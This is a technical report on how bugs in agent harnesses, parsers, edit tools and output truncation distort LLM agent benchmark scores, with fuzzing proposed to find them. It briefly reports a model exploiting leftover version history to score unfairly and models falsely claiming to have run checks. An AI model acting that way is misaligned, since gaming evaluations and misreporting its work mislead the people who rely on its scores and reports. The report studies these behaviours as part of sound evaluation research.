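# Fuzzing agent harnesses and tool interfaces to find faults that distort evaluations

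## What an agent harness does and how a benchmark score is made

A large language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program or search a database, it needs a second program that repeatedly sends it a request, carries out the action its reply calls for, and returns the outcome, until the work is done. Engineers call this second program an agent harness, or sometimes a scaffold, and the model and harness together an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses for software work.

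Benchmarks score agents by the percentage of set tasks they solve. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the model and harness jointly produce every such score. They cite one model that scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another. Readers usually attribute the score to the model alone. Part of such a gap may come from better harness design and part from bugs. A harness that misreads a valid reply, cuts a file short without notice or suppresses an error can make a capable model appear to fail. Fuzzing, which is automatic testing with large numbers of generated inputs, is one way to look for such bugs before they distort a score.

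The word "harness" has older meanings that are still in use. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces it from the test harness in software engineering, a set of scripts that run code under controlled conditions, to the evaluation harness, which runs a model on a set of tasks and collects the results. An agent harness, by contrast, acts while the task is under way. Macedo's definition requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. In a benchmark, the evaluation harness and the agent harness run together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the evaluation harness as the program that supplies the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, and the agent harness as the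 one that processes inputs and handles tool calls. Below, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

### One coding task, from request to score

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session that begins with the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the project's tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the matching test file, edits the source file and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence. The session takes four requests to the model. A benchmark could use the same job as a task.

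The harness starts by building the first request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI does this. The request contains general instructions, a list of tool definitions with the arguments each tool accepts, and a list of messages. Before the user's message, Codex inserts one message about which folders and network connections the shell tool may use, and another with the current directory and shell type. The model has no other source of information about its surroundings, so if the directory in that message is wrong, even a capable model will work from the wrong directory.

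The request then goes to the serving layer, the software that runs the model and converts between its raw text and the messages of an API. This layer flattens the messages into one long prompt, turns the prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), samples new tokens from the model and turns those back into text. The model's instruction to run the tests is still only text between special markers, and a parser has to convert it into a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The open-source serving program vLLM includes such a parser for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The parser looks for the marker that opens a section of tool calls, then extracts the name and arguments of each call. It leaves arguments labelled as strings unchanged and decodes any other type as JSON, a common format for structured data, keeping the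 raw text if the decoding fails. If the parsing code raises an exception, vLLM logs the error and returns the whole output as ordinary text, flagged as containing no tool call.

In Codex, the structured call carries an identifier. The harness runs the command, collects its printed output, and adds the original call and a tool result with the same identifier to the message list. It then sends the whole list back to the model. The tool interface is the part of the harness that reads the call, runs the tool and turns its output into text for the model.

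The list grows with every exchange. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, enough to exhaust the context window. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. When the list passes a set size, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter one, a step called compaction. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, checks for overflow after collecting each tool result.

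The loop normally stops when a reply contains no tool call. A harness that follows this rule would therefore treat the job as finished if the parser's fallback dropped a call after a parsing exception. Limits can also end a run. Anthropic points out that a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the session above before the edit and labelled it an error instead of a success. (Anthropic uses "turn" for one round trip to the model, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the final answer. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, avoids the confusion by using "step" for one request plus the tool runs that follow it.) The full sequence of replies, tool calls and tool results is the run's trajectory.

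The last step is grading. SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks, each drawn from a real code change in one of 12 Python projects. Each task has tests that failed before the change and passed after it. These tests are the main basis for judging the agent's work. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the grader takes the agent's edits as a patch, applies them to the project in an isolated container, runs the tests and writes a report for that task. A summary file then counts the tasks as resolved, unresolved, empty or in error. No tests run for an empty patch. Errors include patches that do not apply, containers that do not start and runs that time out. According to the guide, likely infrastructure failures are flagged but still counted as unresolved or in error, so they stay in the total. When the summary is reduced to the percentage of all tasks resolved, a container that never started lowers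 the score as much as a wrong repair.

### Where a fault can sit

The journey from request to score passes through six parts, and the same failed task can originate in any of them.

| Part | What it does | In the auth.ts task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates text from a prompt | Writes out a call to run the tests |
| Serving layer | Builds the prompt, runs the model, extracts tool calls | Turns marked-up text into a structured call |
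| Harness | Builds requests, runs calls, manages context, ends the run | Returns the test output and sends the next request |
| Tool | Performs one kind of action | Runs a shell command or edits a file |
| Environment | Holds the state on which tools act | The project's files and installed software |
| Grader | Decides whether the finished run solved the task | Tests the edited code |

What the harness handles varies a little from system to system. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that some models lack native support for tool calls, so the harness has to find the call in the model's text. A strict parser may reject a call over a stray comma that a permissive parser would accept, so the same model output can fail in one harness and succeed in another.

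Separating the model from the serving layer matters because the same model can perform very differently on different services. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. The model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 on vLLM before repairs. Anyone who saw only the vLLM result would have concluded that the model was poor at using tools. Moonshot has since released a program to detect such differences. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes releasing a model's weights as only half the work, with the other half being to make the model run correctly elsewhere.

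Human reviewers can also blame a failure on the wrong part of the system. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter killed the orchestrator, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators still attributed most of these failures to one of the other agents.

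### Terms from software testing

Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates inputs and keeps those that reach code no earlier input had reached, so the search reaches deeper into the program. Crashes are easy to notice, but a test can detect a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no exception, warning or other visible sign, only with an oracle, a rule for deciding that observed behaviour is wrong. An oracle can be based on an invariant, a property that must hold on every run. Joshi, who catalogues 30 design decisions in harnesses, gives the example that every call the model issues has exactly one result, matched by its identifier. Differential testing provides another kind of oracle by giving several implementations the same input and examining where they disagree, as the strict and permissive parsers do over the comma.

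A scripted model returns prepared replies in place of a real model, so that engineers can test the harness without a real model's cost and randomness. LLM-dependent harness code is code whose data or control flow depends on the model's output, such as the branch that ends a run when a reply contains no tool call. The harness contract is the set of data shapes, states and message orders that each component requires of the others, including the identifier shared by a tool call and its result.

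### Why rare faults matter

A bug that affects one tool call in two hundred sounds negligible. Over a long run it is not. Suppose that a model would solve a share *s* of the tasks in a perfect harness, that each run makes *n* tool calls, and that each call independently carries a probability *f* of a fault that ruins the run. A run then succeeds only if the model could solve the task and all *n* calls escape the fault, so the measured success rate is

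s(1 − f)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.70, *f* = 0.005 and *n* = 60, the factor (1 − f)ⁿ is about 0.74 and the measured rate is about 0.52. The harness therefore records failures on more than a quarter of the tasks that the model could solve. With five calls per run, the same fault would lower the score by less than two percentage points, and with 300 calls it would lower it to about 0.16.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies similar arithmetic to agents' failures in general, reasoning that a long task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Whether agents behave this way is in dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot settle the question, because a constant risk that differs between tasks can produce the same curve as a risk that changes during each task. The formula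 is best read as a baseline, and at least three of its assumptions can fail.

First, it assumes that the model never recovers from a fault, though in practice models often can. Anthropic's documentation says that after the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach. If the model recovers from four faults in five, the effective *f* in the example drops to 0.001 and the measured rate rises to about 0.66. However, the model needs some sign of the fault to react to, and a silent error may not give one. Recovery also takes extra calls, each of which is another chance for a fault. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can lengthen a task from twenty operations to eighty.

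Independence is also doubtful. Many harness faults have a specific trigger, such as an unusual character in a file, so they occur repeatedly in some runs and never in others. If the faults in the example occurred six at a time in one run out of twenty, the average number per run would be unchanged, but the score would fall only to about 0.67. Repeating the tasks would not remove the error, because the same tasks would keep failing. Outcomes do appear to cluster by task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which repeated runs of one agent on one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected under independence. Differences in task difficulty would produce that pattern without any harness fault, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such faults are.

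Some measurements fall below the baseline instead. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a success rate of 22.2% for one model on long tasks, where compounding predicted 33.0%. It attributes the shortfall to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made one. But clustering of errors alone would raise the success rate, so the shortfall suggests that the risk per step was higher in long tasks than in short ones. Harness faults could also be more likely per step in long tasks, since some harness code, such as compaction, runs only once a conversation has grown long.

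The third assumption is that all tasks are equally exposed to the fault. Anthropic's documentation contrasts a quick question, which may take one or two turns, with a complex task that chains dozens of tool calls. If half the tasks in the example took 2 calls and half took 118, the average score would be about 0.54, close to the original result, but success on the long tasks would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.39 while success on the short ones barely changed. The fault would make the model appear to struggle with long tasks.

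Models can also differ in their exposure to harness faults. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of one engineer's experience, describes a newer model that had started limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After the engineer fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared.

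Faults can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. The faults that matter most in the rest of this report lower scores by hiding successes the model was capable of.

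## Faults between the model's reply and the tool

Before any test could run in the auth.ts session, software had to find the tool call in the model's reply, parse its arguments, check them against the tool's schema (a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts), convert values to the right types, record the call's identifier and start the right tool. A fault at any step can make a correct decision by the model fail, and the model can recover only if its input contains some sign of the fault.

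### Six steps from text to action

The serving layer usually has to find the tool call in the model's reply, and it fails when the model writes calls in one format and the parser searches for another. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, showed this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. With the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0.00 on a set of simple Python calls. With a prompt template and parser made for the Coder models, it scored 0.96. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. Neither component was defective by itself. When Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 replies, they found none that the parser had rejected in violation of its own rules. The server reported success and returned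 an empty list of calls, which is also what it returns when a model makes no call.

The same mismatch hid more calls when the model was larger. On 100 coding problems, the server reported no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models, but a text classifier found unparsed calls in 80 of the largest model's replies and none of the smallest's. Anyone relying on the server's count would have concluded that model size made no difference. However, recovering the calls does not always raise the score much. On 115 customer-service tasks, the repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

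A mismatch can also be intermittent. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports 64 runs of one model that ended because no tool call was detected in a reply. In 60 of them, the final reply was a tool call in a format that the serving program Ollama did not recognise. Ollama parsed calls in 202 of the model's 277 replies, so the model usually used the right format, but one call in the wrong format was enough to end a run.

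In such cases the loop has already stopped, so the model receives no feedback, and the scoring rules may count the failure against it. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries several call formats in turn, but if all of them fail, the benchmark records that the model omitted the call. *ToolFailBench* (2026) leaves one model off its leaderboard partly because the parser may have caused the missing calls. A record with no calls can also mean that the model never ran. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama rejected any request with tool definitions for two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3. After retrying, their harness saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. A simple count of valid calls would have given these models a score of 0%.

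Next, the software decodes the call's arguments, usually from JSON. A missing bracket normally produces an explicit error, which the model can correct. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, notes that mini-SWE-agent, the smallest, now ends a run after a set number of consecutive format errors. A repair that appears to succeed is more dangerous. The harness Pi can repair incomplete JSON while a reply is still arriving. If the reply reached its length limit halfway through a file's contents, the repaired call could pass every check and write only half the file. Pi therefore refuses to run any call from a reply that hit the limit.

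The schema check catches arguments that are well-formed JSON but have the wrong structure. In *Better Models* (2026), Armin Ronacher describes a case involving Pi's edit tool, which accepts a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. Two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added made-up fields, such as "requireUnique" or "in_file". The old and new texts were correct to the byte in the calls Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected the calls and returned an error, and the model usually tried again. The fault did not appear in a fresh, single request, so a quick test of the tool would have missed it, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's long session.

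Some harnesses convert arguments, which is meant to correct small mistakes in the model's reply. Hermes, for example, turns the text "42" into the number 42 where the schema asks for a number. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where a harness's handling of arguments caused faults. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, a model left out the name of the coworker it wanted to question. The harness filled the gap with Python's empty value and ran the tool, which failed with a message that an object "has no attribute 'startswith'" and didn't identify the missing argument. In Google's Gemini-CLI, a model wrote a commit message containing backticks. The harness passed it through the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, so that part of the message disappeared.

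Identifiers matter most when one reply contains several calls. A pull request by citizen204 (2026), *fix(ai-gemini): dedupe functionResponse parts by id, not name*, describes code in the TanStack library that treated results with the same tool name as duplicates. When Gemini called the same tool twice in one turn, the code dropped the second result. Google's API requires one result for every call, so it rejected the next request, and the model received neither the result nor an error.

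In the last step, dispatch, the harness looks up the tool by name and starts it. If the model has invented the name, some harnesses crash and others return an error. Valid calls can also fail to start. In a training run by Wang and Sang, the software executed only the first call in each reply, and 68 further calls never ran. When calls run in parallel, two edits to the same file can overwrite each other. To prevent this, Gemini-CLI runs edits one at a time, and Pi queues the edits to each file.

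### What users reported in four projects

Chen and colleagues looked for what they call agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when harness code mishandles a particular model reply. They collected all 32,373 issues filed up to April 2026 on the public trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, CrewAI and LangChain, another framework for building agents. Keyword filters removed feature requests and questions, leaving 18,161 bug reports, of which 11,288 had reproduction steps that reached a model call. The researchers then kept the 3,037 that had enough discussion or a linked code change. Two of them read these by hand, spending about 150 hours each, and identified 255 agent-reactive bugs.

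They sorted the bugs by what the user saw. A crash ends the session or leaves it unusable. An error in the output appears in place of a normal message while the session continues. In a retry loop, the agent repeats nearly the same action without making progress. In a hang, it does nothing visible.

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
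| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Error in the output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

Silent errors are the largest group, but 72 of the 108 started with the model ignoring an instruction or making a false claim, such as that it had run checks, rather than with a parsing or dispatch fault. Among the bugs with other triggers, which tests of a harness are most likely to find, crashes outnumber silent errors by 69 to 36. These figures probably understate silent errors, because users can report only what they notice.

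The harness strongly influences which symptom appears when a model supplies an unexpected argument value. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases were crashes, because LangChain often passes the underlying Python exception upwards. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model instead, and 13 of its 29 cases were retry loops. In a benchmark, either symptom can turn a minor mistake into a failed task.

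The most discussed issue in the collection, with 81 comments, is a LangChain crash. A user had connected a conversational agent to flan-t5-xl, a Google model, which replied "Assistant, how can I help you today?" LangChain raised an exception because it could not parse the reply. In LangChain's published code for this type of agent, the parser accepts only JSON with an action and its input, even for a final answer. If a reply lacks one of those fields, the code raises a more precise error, but a general exception handler a few lines later catches it and raises "Could not parse LLM output" instead. *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, contributed by Deepak S V, changed the harness for another type of agent to tell the model which marker was missing, so that the model could correct itself.

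In the Gemini-CLI case, a long session stopped mid-response when Google's API reported unequal numbers of function calls and function responses. Every later prompt produced the same error, presumably because the harness kept resending the faulty history. A better reply from the model could not have fixed the session.

In the Codex case, an agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted the conversation, and the shortened version left out those edits. The agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. No exception or warning appeared, so the user could spot the problem only by comparing the conversation with the files. In an unattended benchmark, the run might have ended there with the work half done.

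### Changing only the edit tool

In one of the study's retry loops, the tool worked as designed but the model still failed to make its edit. Gemini-CLI's edit tool required the model to quote the text it wanted to replace. The quotation did not exactly match the file, so the tool reported no occurrences. The agent kept rereading the file and repeating the mistake until it reached a limit or the user closed the session.

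Several harnesses edit files by exact replacement, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text to put in its place. The old text must match the file character for character, including spaces and indentation, and must normally occur only once. A model can therefore produce the right repair and still have the edit fail because it miscopied the surrounding code. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested edit formats on 97 edits that a program had derived from known correct answers, which ruled out copying errors. Search-and-replace still failed on 11 of them, every time because the quoted text appeared in more than one place.

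Some harnesses respond by accepting looser matches. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine methods in turn, starting with an exact match and later ignoring indentation or comparing only the first and last lines of a block. This reduces rejections but risks changing the wrong code, and a rejection the model can see is often safer. In stress tests in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), exact matching never silently applied an edit in the wrong place. Fuzzy matching did so in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts. With bare line numbers, the figure was 99%.

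In February 2026, Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains a variant of Pi, tried another approach and published the results as *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. When the model reads a file, each line arrives with its number and a two- or three-character hash, a short code computed from the line's contents. The second line of a file might appear as `2:f1|  return "world";`. To replace it, the model gives the reference `2:f1` and the new text, without having to copy the old line. The line number also distinguishes identical lines. If the line has changed since the model read it, the hash should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit. But two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 codes, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old code by chance and pass this check.

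Bölük took random files from React, a JavaScript library, and introduced small bugs such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. The model received a plain English description of the bug and had to repair it. Bölük ran each of the 180 tasks three times, with a fresh session for each run. A run passed if the final file matched the original after formatting, so a different but valid repair would have failed. Despite the title, the text reports results for sixteen models, each with three edit tools: exact replacement, the hash method and a patch format like the one in Codex.

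The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, and the hash method matched or beat exact replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% with the patch format to 68.3% with hashes, which mainly shows how badly the patch format suited that model. Bölük reports a patch failure rate of 50.7% for another model, Grok 4. The gains over exact replacement were much smaller. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashes, 5.0 percentage points above what Bölük calls Google's best attempt.

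*Hashline vs Replace*, a small independent test by nwyin, did not consistently reproduce even that advantage. It gave three models 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, with one attempt per task. Averaged over the models, exact replacement scored 83% on Python against 68% for hashes. The two methods tied at 80% on TypeScript, and hashes led by 78% to 75% on Rust. These differences are only suggestive, because one task is worth five points for a single model and the hash results came from earlier runs. nwyin also points out that Bölük's setup gave models feedback from a code-checking tool, which may have affected the results. Of 20 failed replacements in nwyin's runs, about 11 quoted text that was not in the file and only one failed over trailing spaces, so looser matching would have rescued very few of them.

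Bölük's experiment is strong evidence that an edit tool poorly suited to a model can by itself change the model's score by tens of points, but weak evidence that line hashes are the best edit tool in general.

### Bugs and poor fits

A harness has a bug when it breaks its own rules or the API's. The mismatch between calls and responses in Gemini-CLI is a clear example. Barbaste and colleagues found another in the harness OpenCode. According to the description given to the model, OpenCode's edit tool will fail unless the model has first read the file, but the code doesn't check for this. Exact replacement, by contrast, follows its own rules when it rejects an inaccurate quotation, and so does Pi when it rejects an invented field. Such interfaces may suit some models poorly without being faulty.

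The combination of template and parser in Wang and Sang's experiment is harder to classify. Each part followed its own specification, and the error came from using them together. For an evaluation, it is best to treat the combination as a fault, because the operator meant the server to pass on tool calls and it passed on none.

Users and developers often disagree about such cases. In 168 of Chen and colleagues' 255 issues, users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 issues and attributed 39 to the model. In 116, they responded without deciding where the fix belonged. LangChain's documentation on parsing failures suggests both kinds of fix, clearer formatting instructions or a more capable model.

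A poor fit between model and harness can also develop over time. Ronacher found that Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, accepts alternative names for arguments and repairs broken Unicode. If Anthropic trained its newer models in a similar harness, the training would have done little to discourage stray fields. This is Ronacher's hypothesis, and Anthropic's training environments are not public. Whatever the cause, the same reply can succeed in Claude Code and fail in Pi. A lower score in Pi would accurately reflect how the model performs in Pi, but would be a poor guide to how well it can program.

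Harness developers can reduce such failures, but each remedy changes what the benchmark measures. One remedy is to match the edit tool to the model. OpenCode already gives GPT models a patch tool and most others search-and-replace, and Willison (2026) asks whether harnesses like Pi should do the same. Two models' scores would then no longer come from the same interface. Another remedy is a more forgiving parser. In an early run of the experiment in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models copied the label "you:" from an example in the prompt, and the parser rejected their replies. The models copied the label more often in some harnesses than in others, which spoiled the comparison between harnesses. The repeat run used a new example and a parser that removes such labels.

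A third option is constrained decoding, in which the serving layer prevents the model from producing tokens that would violate the schema. It eliminated the invented fields in Ronacher's tests. Wang and Sang used it with Llama-3.1-8B, which had called a nonexistent tool on 22 of 100 problems. The wrong calls stopped, and solved problems rose from 44 to 61. But when Tang and Zheng forced small models to make a valid call on every turn, the weaker ones could no longer stop, and one continued for 869 turns before the researchers ended the run.

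Bugs and poor fits also need different tests. A scripted model can expose a bug, since one prepared reply is enough to show that the harness breaks its own rule. Measuring a poor fit requires real models, because its effect on a score depends on how often each model produces replies that the interface rejects.

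## Faults in what the tool sends back

In the auth.ts session, the model's only evidence that three tests had failed was the test runner's output, as returned by the harness. The test runner writes raw bytes. The harness collects them, decodes them into text, shortens the text if it is too long, adds any error or timeout message, and puts the result into the next request. A fault at any stage leaves the model with false or missing information, so a decision that is sensible given that information can still be wrong. The trajectory often hides the loss because, as Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan point out in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), a run's log records what the harness delivered to the model, not what the tool produced.

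### From bytes to text

An encoding defines which bytes stand for which characters. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an unaccented letter takes one byte and é takes two, so the ten-character file name "résumé.txt" takes 12 bytes. Suppose a tool prints this name and the harness keeps only the first 7 bytes of any output. The first six bytes hold "résum" and the seventh is the first half of the second é. Real limits are thousands of times larger, but they can also split a character.

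Strict decoding raises an exception on the half character. If the harness passes the exception on, the model at least receives a sign that something went wrong and can try another command. The message may still mislead it. *Custom Tools*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, explains this type of exception as a sign that the output is binary data. If nothing handles the exception, the run ends.

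A decoder that replaces invalid bytes produces "résum�" instead, without raising an error. But if the model tries to open a file with that name, the tool won't find it, and the model may make several calls looking for it. The replacement character also takes three bytes in UTF-8, so the shortened text is now 9 bytes long and exceeds the 7-byte limit.

The worst outcome occurs when a strict decoder fails inside a broad exception handler that returns an empty string. The model then gets the same output as it would for an empty folder. It may report that the file does not exist, or overwrite the original by creating a new "résumé.txt", and the trajectory will contain no sign of an error.

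A harness can avoid splitting a character by cutting the output after the last complete one. That alone would give "résum", a plausible but wrong name, so the harness also needs to add a notice that text is missing. Removing the size limit would not always prevent the split, because some harnesses read output in chunks and decode each chunk separately. If "résumé.txt" arrived in chunks of 7 and 5 bytes, replacing the invalid bytes would turn it into "résum��.txt". Chunk boundaries can depend on timing, so the fault might not recur when an engineer repeats the command.

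Inspect allows both strict decoding and replacement in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where tools run. According to UK AISI, Inspect's instructions for adding new sandboxes let a sandbox raise a decoding error if it does not support the replacement character. The same command can therefore return an error in one sandbox and slightly damaged text in another.

Code that decodes tool output with the wrong encoding can corrupt the text without raising an exception. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a similar bug in how Inspect read task configurations from the Hugging Face website. Inspect used the computer's default encoding, so on some Windows machines accented text crashed the program or changed silently. Under one common Windows encoding, for example, "résumé.txt" becomes "rÃ©sumÃ©.txt".

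Numbers in a tool's output can also change. *Claude Code Bug*, a bug report by rrwright, describes a command whose output, 348555896224571969, appeared in the Claude Code harness as 348555896224571970. Reading the output as a floating-point number would explain the difference, since the usual format can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion exactly. An identifier that is off by one looks normal, and a model that copied it into its next call would request the wrong record.

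### When the output is too long

Harnesses need some limit on output. Rao's change to Codex, *fix: limit output size for exec command in unified exec*, describes sessions in large projects that became sluggish and then crashed. One of Codex's ways of running commands streamed output without a limit, and listing every file in a large repository was enough to reproduce the problem.

A badly written output limit can remove far more than it should. An early version of Codex kept at most 10 KB or 256 lines of output, but discarded the entire chunk that crossed the limit. The developer who fixed this in *include fractional portion of chunk that exceeds stdout/stderr limit (#497)* had asked Codex to list a directory tree. The model received no file names, only a notice that the output was too long and the exit code 0, which means success.

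Two limits that each look correct can also lose output when combined. Cursor's command-line agent showed the model the first 20,000 characters of a command's output, but saved the full output to a file only if it exceeded 40,000. A 30,000-character output therefore lost its last third, and the model could recover it only by running the command again. Tests that used only very short and very long outputs would have missed this fault, which a reply in the Cursor forum thread *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool* confirmed.

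The harness's own features may also rely on the shortened text. For example, Claude Code links a session to the pull request (a proposed code change) that the model creates. Anthropic fixed a bug in which this feature missed the pull request if the command's output exceeded a 30K limit.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how truncating tool results affects an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, their harness cut the JSON text of 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (about a third) at a fixed length, which made every one of them invalid JSON. The tool always wrote its fields in the same order, so the cuts kept removing the same ones. In 742 calls, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time, while another list later in the same results reached it only 4.7% of the time. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so lack of space did not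 force the cuts.

The agent made 40 to 55 correct diagnoses out of 60 on faults whose evidence lay in the early list, but only 0 to 24 on faults whose evidence lay in the late one. This suggests that the cut lowered the score, but the second kind of fault may also be harder to diagnose. To separate the two explanations, the researchers repaired the harness and then restored only the cut. The agent named the right process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68.

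They next reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the culprit from every process listing. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent again succeeded in all 15 runs, using 76 calls. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording and showed up near the top of other tables.

A less conspicuous culprit may leave evidence in only one place. In a recording from a real deployment, truncation removed all 128 records in the list that contained the culprit. The agent found the culprit in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the faulty one. If the repair made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the repaired runs about one time in eight. The experiments give good evidence that truncation makes an agent do more work, and weaker evidence that it causes wrong answers. The extra work can itself make an agent fail tasks when a benchmark limits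 steps or time.

Truncation is much rarer in ordinary coding work. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source coding harnesses. The median tool output was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness, while SWE-agent by default truncates only outputs longer than 100,000 characters. Truncation notices appeared in just 0.92% of 56,164 outputs, but in 367 of the 600 runs. A bug in the truncation code could therefore affect most runs. The dataset excludes runs that reached their step limit, so it may understate how often long outputs occur.

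### Which part to keep

| Remedy | What the model still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the head | The first lines, such as a compiler's first error | Loses the final status and any summary of test results |
| Keep the tail | The final status and last error | Loses the first error, column headings and the start of any list |
| Keep both ends | How the output began and ended | Loses the middle, which may contain the details of a failed test |
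| Drop whole lines or records | Complete entries in a readable format | Needs code that understands the format, and still loses the dropped entries |
| Save everything to a file and return its path | A short preview, with the rest available on request | Needs further tool calls, which the model may not make |

Frameworks differ widely in how they shorten tool output. Of the seven that Sehgal and colleagues examined, LangChain's core library had a function that kept only the first 500 characters, and smolagents removed the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three did not shorten tool output at all, so only the context window limited its length. Only one had a tool that cut output by whole lines and notified the model that it had done so.

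When a harness shortens long output, the best part to keep depends on the command. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which introduces a small harness called Simple Strands Agent, reports that plain truncation worked badly because the end of the output often gives the job's status. The harness therefore keeps a limited number of lines from each end and condenses the middle. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a harness that saves the output to a file and shows the model the head and tail, with a notice between them giving the full size and the file's path.

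The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* saves any output over 8,000 characters to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview. The same threshold applies when the model reads the file back, so a model that tries to read the whole file at once may get only another preview. To see the full output, it has to read the file in parts.

Saving the output helps only if the model later reads it. In the session logs studied in *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), agents never asked for the second part of a shortened response. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites similar findings for results a harness has moved to external storage, but also notes that files help when the material is far larger than the context window.

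Kumar's results are more encouraging. When the truncation notice suggested a way to recover, such as a narrower search, the model narrowed its query in its next action in 76.9% of 468 cases. After a notice with no suggestion, it did so in 44.0% of 50 cases. The notices were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap, but a suggestion is easy to add. The unit in the notice may matter too. Codex used to give the number of omitted lines, but *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)* changed this to the number of tokens removed, which is less useful to a model deciding which lines to request.

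Joshi warns that saved files may contain passwords or keys that the harness has not removed. A file saved inside the project could also end up in the patch that the grader applies.

The effect of a size limit on a benchmark score is hard to measure. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and at first concluded that truncation made no difference to cost. A later check found that the logs had kept only 2,000-character previews of each result, so nobody could tell whether the lower limit had taken effect.

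### Empty results and swallowed exceptions

Many commands, such as one that creates a folder, print nothing when they succeed. A search that finds no matches also prints nothing. If the harness returns an empty string both in these cases and when it has lost the output, the model can't tell success from failure. It may repeat a command that worked or continue as if a failed one had worked. Joshi suggests replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)". That sentence must depend on the command's exit code, or a failed command will look successful too.

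Tools can also give misleading empty results when they return only part of what a program wrote. Programs usually send error messages to a separate stream, called standard error. Inspect's sample tool for listing files returns the normal output if the command succeeds, and otherwise raises an error containing the text from standard error. Without that check, a folder that does not exist would look like an empty one.

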